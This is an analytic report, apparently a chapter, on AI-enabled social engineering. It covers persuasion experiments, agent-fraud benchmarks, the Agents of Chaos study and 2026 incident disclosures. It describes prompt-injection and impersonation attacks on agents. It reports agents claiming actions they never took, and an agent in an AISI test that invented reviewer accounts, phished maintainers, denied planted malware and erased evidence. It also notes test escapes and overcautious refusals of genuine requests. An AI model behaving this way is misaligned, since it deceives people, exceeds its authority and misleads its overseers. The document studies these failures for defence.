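A later experiment suggests that AI systems have much less influence when they have to wait for a suitable moment to raise a subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 Americans to use a general-purpose chatbot. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

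Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue for basic income. The topic came up in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even for people who did receive the message, the researchers estimate that the effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, so a passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

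Velez and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study also had a large effect. But they show that an experiment which guarantees a persuasive conversation can exaggerate how much influence a chatbot has in daily use. This correction is important for politics but less reassuring about fraud, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for Priya to mention bank details. The attacker can raise the subject in one email, and changing a supplier's account is an ordinary reason to write.

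The effects also need to last much longer in politics than in fraud, where the victim has to stay convinced only until the bank has sent the money. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a drop that might disappoint a political campaign.

Neither study tests what happens when an attacker exploits an existing relationship. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, the two sides were strangers, and the researchers note that messages within relationships can be unusually effective. Velez and colleagues came a little closer, because their participants had used the chatbot for a month before someone secretly changed its instructions, much as an attacker might take over a trusted assistant. However, average trust in the chatbot had reached only 3.42 out of 5, and participants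 knew they were in a study. The effect was larger among participants who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Both studies also test whether an AI system can make people change their minds or give money away, which is different from the danger in a false invoice. Priya already intends to pay Marlow Timber, so the attacker only needs her to accept one new detail because she believes it came from Tom. An AI system could achieve that without being unusually persuasive, and a very persuasive stranger might fail.

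### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares an AI stranger with an AI impostor while keeping the request the same. A large employer could do so with staff who had agreed in advance to occasional security tests without knowing when they would happen. Researchers would randomly assign each target to receive a request in one of three ways:

- An AI system writes as an employee whom the target has never met.
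- The same AI system writes as a colleague with whom the target regularly works.
- The AI system deceives that real colleague, who may then pass on the request personally.

The request would have to be harmless but against the organisation's rules, such as adding an outside address to a confidential project's mailing list. It would also have to be something a new employee might plausibly ask for, or the stranger would be at an unfair disadvantage, as in the Indiana experiment. The AI system would need to answer questions in every group, because reassurance is part of what makes automation useful to an attacker.

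Comparing the first two groups would show how much the relationship increases the success rate. If the stranger did almost as well as the false colleague, persuasive skill or the request itself would explain most of the danger. If the stranger usually failed and the false colleague usually succeeded, access to a trusted identity would matter more. To isolate what AI contributes, the researchers would also need human impostors to make the same requests under the same two identities.

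The real colleague's group is harder to interpret because the attacker has to persuade the colleague, who then has to persuade the target. Suppose that 40% of targets comply with the false colleague. If half of the real colleagues pass on the request, and 60% of the people they ask comply, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The real colleague would then be the most convincing sender, but enlisting one would work less often than impersonating one. Researchers would have to count every colleague who refused, checked or ignored the message, because counting only the requests that reached a target would make enlistment look more effective than it is.

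Such an experiment would need far more people than the 22 in the trust study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15%, researchers would need about 700 targets in each group, plus 700 colleagues for the third group. Both the targets and the colleagues would have to consent, whereas the Indiana researchers did not need consent from the people whose names they used.

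## Experiments in which an AI agent is the trusted intermediary

When an AI agent handles someone's messages and payments, its owner trusts it to read incoming mail accurately and act as instructed, and other people treat its messages as the owner's. In *Multimodal-SEA*, for example, each agent replies directly to people who message its owner, and it can retrieve the owner's contacts, family details, bank cards and payment passwords.

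An attacker who deceives the agent can take the owner's money or use the owner's name to deceive other people. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, invented an emergency involving a dangerous man and asked Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and within minutes several people got in touch to ask about the message. Deceiving Ash let the researcher reach more people than an attacker could by deceiving Dana, who is a credible messenger to one colleague.

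### False facts and planted instructions

Suppose the furniture maker has an agent that pays Marlow Timber every month. An attacker could email it a lie, such as new bank details in Tom's name. Or the attacker could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in an invoice that tells the agent to send the money elsewhere and leave the payment out of its report to Priya. An agent deceived by the lie is still trying to follow its owner's instruction to pay Marlow. A filter can look for commands where they don't belong, such as in an invoice, but a lie may not contain any.

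In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five web-browsing agents, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, on 500 tasks such as shopping and filling in surveys. Each web page gave a plausible but false reason for doing something risky, such as entering a card number. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and 75.8% when the page used the forged identity of a trusted organisation or contact. Removing words such as "official" and "bank" from those pages lowered the average success rate by 14.3%.

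The agents were most vulnerable when the risky request matched their task. Attacks succeeded in just over half of the tests when the request contradicted the user's goal, compared with 81% when the request fitted the goal but the page contradicted something the agent already knew, such as an organisation's real web address. A false Marlow invoice resembles the second case, because the agent is supposed to pay Marlow and only the destination is wrong.

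Built-in warnings helped little. Attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time against one agent that had instructions to stop if an action seemed harmful. Wu and colleagues got better results from a separate module that compared each planned action with the user's goal and with known facts, such as the correct address for a reply. It reduced attack success by up to 78% and added about 8% to the running time. The module needs reliable records, so it would catch a lookalike of Tom's address only if the real one was on file.

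### The SEA benchmark

The SEA benchmark (He et al., November 2026) tests agents in conversation, where a human fraudster could answer their doubts in a way that a web page can't. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays the attacker and poses as a relative, colleague or other contact. The agent can use more than 30 simulated applications to make payments, search for information and contact people. The attacker can send messages but can't change the agent's instructions or the results its tools return. An attack succeeds if the agent loses money or leaks sensitive information.

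The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, covering areas such as payments, work and travel. The researchers designed them with anti-fraud specialists and spent about an hour on each. Many attacks start with a small request and then ask for more. In one, someone claiming to be a mother whose husband is in hospital first asks for $50 for parking and food. The researchers found that agents tended to judge each payment separately and overlook the growing total.

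The table gives the attack success rate for each of the 11 models. In the prompt injection tests, the attacker told the same kind of story but added commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules.

| Model | Chinese, story only | English, story only | Chinese, with injection | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | 42.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
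| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 15.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 66.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 70.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 94.4% |

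Every model failed some of the tests, but small differences in the table mean little. GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, for example, differ by only two of the 160 Chinese tasks. The amounts lost varied far more than the success rates. GPT-5.4 lost an average of ¥53 per Chinese task, compared with ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

A model that resists fraud in one language may not resist it in another. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often in English as in Chinese, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded less often in English. Across the models, attacks in workplace settings succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The researchers wrote separate tasks for each language to suit local customs and applications, so the gap may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

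Adding commands helped the attacker against most models but made Claude Opus 4.6 much harder to deceive, apparently because the commands revealed the attack. He et al. conclude that resisting false stories and resisting prompt injection are separate abilities. The results support this for blunt commands, but a subtler injection might not have alerted Opus 4.6.

The agents had standing instructions to verify suspicious requests through independent channels, but the models checked only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked in the Chinese tests, and none checked as many as 32%. GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate but checked only 13.8%, so its resistance seems to have come from general caution. The researchers did not test how GPT-6 handled genuine requests, so the results don't show how much that caution would hinder its owner.

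An average success rate doesn't show how dangerous the best attacks are. *ScamWorld* (2026), another November benchmark, exposed agents running on six models to 363 scam websites. Of these, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. A criminal who finds a site that deceives every model can keep using it. Some agents also speculated that they were being tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so most often, in 70% of its runs. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its results will understate the risk in ordinary use.

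### When accomplices answer the phone

SEA has four difficulty levels, which vary how much the attacker knows and whether the agent can check the story.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What happens if the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Real contacts answer truthfully |
| 2 | Basic facts about the owner and family | Real contacts answer truthfully |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as medical history and past payments | Nobody can be reached and searches find nothing |
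| 4 | The same detailed records | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

At the first two levels, an agent that calls the owner's mother will hear that she is fine and not in hospital. Qwen3-8B still fell for 72.5% of the attacks at level 1. The rate rose to 94.9% at level 4.

At level 4, the agent can get a false confirmation even from a number that the attacker did not supply. The agent finds the father's number in its owner's address book, but an accomplice answers and says that the father is in hospital. In one test, DeepSeek-v4-pro contacted all five people or services it could use to check the story and scored 100% on the benchmark's measure of verification. All five falsely confirmed the story, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments.

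Few real criminals could control a whole family's phones and messages at once, but one hijacked mailbox, such as Tom's, may be enough against a company.

Attack success rose most sharply at level 3, and the added effect of accomplices at level 4 varied by model. He et al. take this as confirmation that open verification channels are the main defence. But level 3 also gives the attacker much more information, and its attacks contain five to eight requests instead of one to three, so the agent has more chances to make a mistake. To isolate the effect of verification, the researchers would need to close the channels while keeping the attack the same.

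In another level 4 conversation, GLM-5 recognised one kind of fraud and missed another. It paid a supposed mother ¥10,250 in six transfers. When she sent a link to a page that required payment login details, GLM-5 refused to use it and recommended the hospital's own payment desk, but in the same message offered to transfer any money she needed for the fees. GLM-5 wrote as the son throughout, and eventually claimed to have reached the hospital and to be looking for parking. A real mother reading those messages would have had no sign that her son had not written them.

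### Safety prompts and adversarial training

The simplest defence is to give the agent stricter instructions. He et al. added five rules to the standing instructions of two models, including rules to verify a requester's identity before any transfer and to put verification ahead of urgency. They also trained Qwen3-8B to resist attacks. The table shows the results in Chinese, including a test with 40 genuine requests from real contacts.

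| Model and defence | Attack success, story only | Attack success, with injection | Genuine requests completed | Genuine requests completed after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 12.5% |
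| Qwen3-8B after adversarial training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% |

With the safety prompt, one of the 160 Chinese-language attacks that used a story alone succeeded against GPT-5.4, but 45.0% succeeded when the attacker added injected commands. The prompt was less effective in English, where 16.3% of attacks succeeded with a story alone and 70.6% with injected commands.

Even without the safety prompt, GPT-5.4 completed barely a quarter of genuine requests in the Chinese tests. The prompt made it check every request it completed, but also raised its refusal rate for genuine requests from 45% to 55%. An owner might turn the prompt off if the agent refused to pay most real bills. GLM-5 remained far more useful with the same prompt, although more than a third of attacks on it still succeeded.

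A test by the security company Varonis suggests that strict instructions can also fail in the workplace. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes Pinchy, an email agent the company built with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*, Varonis filled the agent's inbox with invented company data and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with ordinary instructions and with a strict set designed to detect phishing.

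According to a summary by Paubox, an email company, the agent blocked a malicious application and eventually recognised a fake gift card page. However, when an email from a supposed team leader described an emergency, the agent sent passwords to an outside address. It also sent a customer database to someone who claimed to need it for a presentation. Both models failed these two tests, even with the strict instructions. Varonis ran only four scenarios and sells security products, so the test gives no useful estimate of how often such failures occur.

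Adversarial training changes the model itself. GPT-5.4 wrote practice attacks and carried them out against Qwen3-8B in the simulated applications. Training rewarded Qwen3-8B for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalised it for sending money or using stored passwords. GPT-5.4 then revised its attacks based on the results, and the cycle repeated. Training also included genuine requests, so that Qwen3-8B could not succeed by refusing everything.

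This training cut attack success by more than half, and the trained model still completed most genuine requests, usually after checking them. It also worked in English, where the attack success rate fell from 90.0% to 41.3%. The training attacks were separate from the 320 test tasks, but GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both. The model may have partly learned to resist GPT-5.4 in particular, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

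Attacks designed by humans also succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set designed by language models. The models' attacks asked for unrealistic sums too early or referred to details that did not exist. An agent that can resist attacks designed by today's models may still be fooled by one that an experienced fraudster planned.

### Claims to have acted

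Some agents avoided losing money by making up actions. For example, they wrote that they had called the police when they had not used the telephone tool. He and colleagues counted every claimed action that was missing from the agent's records. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims in the 160 Chinese tasks, compared with 54 for GPT-6 and 287 for Gemini 3.1. Adding the safety prompt to GLM-5 raised its count from 187 to 221, while adversarial training reduced Qwen3-8B's from 120 to 37.

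The researchers argue that an agent that makes such claims would be equally unreliable in normal work, but their results offer only limited support. In the 40 genuine Chinese requests, no model made more than five false claims, and Opus 4.6 made three. Genuine requests probably led to shorter conversations, which would explain part of the difference. The harm from a false claim also depends on who receives it. Falsely telling a fraudster that the police are on their way may do no harm, but an owner who reads the same message may decide not to call them.

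The count of false claims is also incomplete. It is zero for GLM-5's conversation with the supposed mother, although the agent falsely said that the son had arrived at the hospital. The count seems to cover only claims about actions that an agent could have taken with its tools, so it misses false statements about the owner.

Shapira and colleagues observed a more harmful example with Ash, which ran on the Kimi K2.5 model. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a password secret and later to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the online mailbox. Ash had lost access to its own email, and the researcher had a false assurance that the password was safe.

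### A changed display name

For *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study from February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents that ran continuously, had their own email accounts and files, and could run commands on their own machines. The agents used Discord, a messaging service, to talk to people and each other. Ash and three others ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

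The clearest impersonation attack needed almost no technical skill. A researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner, and asked for privileged information. Ash refused because the account's fixed Discord ID number didn't match Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private conversation under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier exchange there, so it had no record of the failed attempt and accepted the display name and confident tone as proof of identity.

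Posing as Chris, the researcher got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change its name and give someone else administrative control. Several researchers had already tried to impersonate an owner and failed, but anyone who knew the owner's name could have repeated the method that worked.

The researchers suggest putting the owner's fixed Discord number in the agent's permanent instructions. That would have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't help against an email or a message from the owner's hijacked Discord account, which would still have the right number. Ash made much the same mistake Priya would make if she trusted a familiar name on an email without checking the address. But if Priya had already caught someone posing as Tom, she would probably remember it when the next message came.

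One of the agents refused all of a researcher's more technical attacks, which used coded commands, instructions inside an image and fake system settings. An agent that can detect planted instructions may still give its owner's privileges to anyone who uses the owner's name.

Some refusals were also easy to get around. An agent called Jarvis, also running on Kimi K2.5, would not give a researcher a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it, including the number.

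### A refusal that would also shut out the real owner

A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The researcher asked them to ignore the "fake" Andy while the real one recovered access. Both agents refused and identified the message as social engineering.

Doug and Mira were right, but their method would have given the same answer if the story had been true. They asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account and got a reply saying it was still Andy, which a criminal who had stolen the account would also have sent. They also treated each other's agreement as extra evidence, although both relied on that one account.

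The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that the sender controlled these methods and so would be deciding what counted as proof. The objection was reasonable, since a criminal can fake a photograph or look up personal details. But rejecting this proof left a genuine owner who had lost both accounts with no way to convince the agents, while a thief in control of those accounts could have kept giving them orders.

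A test that counts only successful attacks would record this as a complete success for Doug and Mira. To tell whether agents can distinguish an owner from an impostor, researchers would have to include a real account theft in half of the cases. The agents would also need a way to reach the owner that doesn't depend on either account, such as a trusted colleague who could speak to Andy in person.

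Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 faced different attacks, so the results can't show whether Claude resists impersonation better than Kimi.

### False assurance passed from agent to agent

An agent may also receive a false claim from another agent that doesn't intend to deceive it. Ash became such a messenger after a researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in unusual ways, and Ash followed them, even trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked, so they received the researcher's rules from a familiar colleague, much as Priya received the false bank details from Dana.

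Agents that share information can spread warnings as well as bad judgements. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After reading Mira's account of the request, Doug warned that it looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to be more cautious.

In October 2026, Boots proposed a framework that separates identity, evidence and permission. It describes such cases but doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. The accompanying measurements come from a single small model, Qwen3-4B, which played all the agents in two fictional tasks.

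In one experiment, an agent agreed to prepare a draft for its user. Another agent then asked for the draft to be released outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. The first agent requested the release in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%). When the other agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason for the release, this rose to 58 of 60 (96.7%). The drafts were accurate, so fact-checking them would have found nothing wrong.

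Claiming authority made no measurable difference because the agent requested an unapproved action in every case, with or without the claim. The experiment therefore can't show whether this model is susceptible to claims of authority.

An earlier relationship can also influence larger models. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents chatted briefly before one tried to persuade the other. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 all became easier to persuade after friendly conversation, even though the arguments stayed the same. The trust a model expressed in a questionnaire was a poor guide to how it behaved, so asking an agent whether it trusts another is unlikely to reveal how easily the other could mislead it. These models are now old, and the study tested opinions and investment games rather than fraudulent payments.

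Boots also tested two defences. Showing agents where a report had come from raised unapproved requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. The reason is unclear, but knowing a report's origin evidently did not help the model judge what it was allowed to do. The other defence gave agents trusted checks of the evidence and told them to compare each action with what the user had permitted. It reduced unapproved requests to 15%, and the agents still completed all 80 legitimate tasks. The experiment did not separate the effects of the checks and the instructions, so the instructions alone might achieve much less.

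In a November follow-up, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) examined what happens when a false claim passes through several honest agents. The study again used Qwen3-4B, this time for twelve agents that researched, checked and published short reports. An attacker gave false reports to one of the research agents, and the rest saw only what other agents passed on. Of the 90 reports the agents published, 21 contained incorrect information labelled as verified.

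Agents accepted the false claim about as often when one publisher made it (45 of 60 cases) as when several did (47 of 60). This is only weak evidence that agents resist the appearance of agreement, because in one of the two tasks they accepted the claim every time from a single publisher, so adding publishers could not raise the rate.

Correcting the original source did not fully repair the later reports. When every agent received a correction, 14.4% of their decisions were still wrong. The figure fell to 8.1% when the correction also listed the reports that had relied on the false claim. Similarly, if the furniture maker's purchasing agent passed false bank details to its accounts agent, telling the purchasing agent about the fraud would not necessarily remove the details from the payment list.

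Even after the corrections, the coordinating agents requested an unapproved action every time. None of these requests took effect, because a separate program checked each one against the user's actual permissions and blocked it.

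## Incidents in which AI operations worked through unwitting people

In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed incidents outside the laboratory in which AI systems helped to deceive real people, or tried to. Several of these incidents relied on people to pass the deception on unknowingly.

In some of these incidents, people chose to deceive and used a chatbot to help, while in others, people gave an AI agent a task and the agent devised the deception itself. An agent "chose" to deceive here if nobody instructed it to and the plan appeared in its own output, regardless of what the model understood. An AI company can stop a customer who runs a fraud by banning them, but a ban doesn't help when the customer is honest and the plan comes from the model.

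### A false research centre with real researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind apparently independent organisations or people. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that it presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many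 of them original research. OpenAI believes the staff worked in good faith and did not know who employed them.

The operation enlisted the researchers, who gave it genuine work and a local presence that a chatbot could not have supplied. Anyone who contacted the centre to check on the operation could have reached real employees who believed in it, much as Priya would have reached Dana. Using the name Mia Clark was not impersonation in the sense used so far, because the researchers did not already trust a real person of that name.

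The operation's forgeries had better-documented effects than the centre's articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one from May 2026. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Any school that obeyed would have unwittingly helped the operation by giving journalists a real event to report. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

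It is less certain that Peruvian schools held the events. The claim that some sent back photographs comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for things they had not done. The evidence from Ecuador is somewhat better because it does not depend on the operators' word. *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian article from BlackSeaNews that relies on other outlets, reports that similar false orders led some schools there to stage a pledge of loyalty to the president and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. Regional media covered the scandal, and the education minister condemned it.

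The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They did use it for translation, some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to BlackSeaNews, they also asked it to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own. Writing the reports with ChatGPT helped expose the operation because, as *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains, they shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

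Some of the false stories spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind about Ukraine.

### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used seven false names and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

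An editor who accepts an article lends it the outlet's name, and readers who have never heard of the author may trust the article for that reason. Most of the deception therefore enlisted editors as unknowing messengers. Like the callers in the Dutch experiments who claimed to be IT staff, the invented journalists relied on a familiar role rather than posing as contributors the editors already knew.

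Some outlets lent more credibility than others. Bot Mutiny, citing NPR, names two of them, the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before publication, so an article there carried the site's name without an editor's approval. A count of 100 articles therefore does not show how many an editor had approved.

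The operators used ChatGPT to polish the English of long articles and draft the pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An editor who might once have been suspicious of awkward English can't tell from good English who wrote an article.

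The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments 2 on its scale and the articles 4. The group's writing did much better when somebody else's publication carried it, although long articles and short comments differ in other ways. In 2024, LAist quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo making a similar point, that AI can generate content but doesn't solve the problem of putting it in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

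OpenAI also reports that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This comparison is partly circular if OpenAI measures reach on its own scale, because news coverage raises a campaign's rating on that scale. One of the outlets that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI has not shown how many of those followers read them.

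An earlier Russian operation used experts' reputations without recruiting the experts. The International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts in Israel, displayed a list of affiliates. Brandt reports in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the list included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. This tactic is closer to impersonation and is easier to expose, because the real expert will deny any connection, while an employee of the Social Research Center would have confirmed one. The campaign also published copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it seemed to have reached relatively small audiences.

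OpenAI has a stake in all these cases. It owns the records, decides what to publish and benefits from appearing vigilant. It may also prefer to present its product as a minor convenience, as when it says that AI made "some of the workflows easier". Outsiders can check the published articles, the official denials and the Burke Institute's list, but they can much less easily check the private chats, on which OpenAI's account of the AI's role depends. OpenAI also inferred that the Latin American staff were unwitting, though the quality of their research makes this plausible.

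### Agents that invented their own reviewers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the most detailed public case of agents choosing deception. It occurred in a test AISI ran involving models developed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents had no instructions about deceiving real people.

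Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence lasted about a day and a half. According to Willison's (2026) account of AISI's technical report, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

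The agent needed a maintainer's approval, so it researched the maintainers and set up a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names. Straight Arrow's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* adds that the agent wrote some messages in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent also rewrote the code's history to remove evidence and claimed the malicious part was an accident. The second account then defended the change, and the first account thanked it for its independent verification. A summary of the model's reasoning records a plan to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

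Like the accounts that pressed the XZ Utils maintainer, the false reviewers made it look as if other people agreed, without posing as anyone the maintainers knew. The attack as a whole was attempted enlistment, because users would have trusted the change once a real maintainer approved it. The agent came closer to impersonation when it left a false message that appeared to come from an automated bot, telling other AI agents that the change already had approval. AISI does not describe any takeover of a maintainer's account.

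AISI found no evidence that the deception worked on a person. A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment meant for such tests, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Other AI agents were more receptive. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

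AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. The GitHub user had apparently noticed the malware earlier, since the agent had time to deny it, alter the evidence and arrange an endorsement before the run ended.

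AISI is an interested party too, because its job is to find dangerous behaviour. But it admitted that its own choices helped cause the incident, which an institution has little reason to invent. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules, and AISI plans an outside review by the evaluation group METR.

It is unclear how far the agent recognised that the maintainers were real. Delaying a comment to make it look independent is meant to mislead its readers, but a model might plan the same thing if it believed the readers were fictional. The evidence about the agent's reasoning is also indirect, because it comes from summaries written by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model refused to continue because the plans involved social engineering, and AISI took this refusal as support for its view that the reasoning was deceptive.

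### Other incidents during tests

Several companies have disclosed tests in which agents reached real systems, but few of those tests involved lying to people. The table draws on The Record, Bot Mutiny, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Disclosure | What the agents did | Did they deceive people? |
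|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Escaped a closed test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face | None reported |
| Anthropic, July | Compromised three organisations' systems; one agent published a malicious software package | No direct deception reported |
| Meta, August | Exploited a vulnerability at another company after a testing error gave the model internet access | None reported |
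| Anthropic, October | Sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide | Yes, through a police tip form |

The malicious package in Anthropic's account ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, but it may have deceived fewer than 15 people, because automated programs also download software. The false homicide tip fits none of the three routes, since police have no reason to trust a stranger's tip without checking it. All four accounts come from the companies that built the models.

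### Objections from rarity, failure and test conditions

Some experts attribute the AISI incident more to the test's design than to the agents. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so agents wrongly treated the challenge as impossible to solve within its intended scope.

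This explains a good deal, but not everything. In some runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. Asking for a hack inside a simulated network is also different from asking for false reviewers to mislead a volunteer outside it. Under Anthropic's published rules, its models should basically never lie to the people they deal with. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it".

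The disclosures are a poor guide to how common these incidents are. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The gap probably reflects what the agents could access and what the reviewers were looking for as much as any difference between the models. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

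Simulations can measure how often an agent behaves this way in one fixed situation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI built a large evaluation in which a simulator supplied every response, so no message could reach a real person. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence that the problem won't simply disappear in newer models, but any rate measured in a simulation depends on how its designers built the situation.

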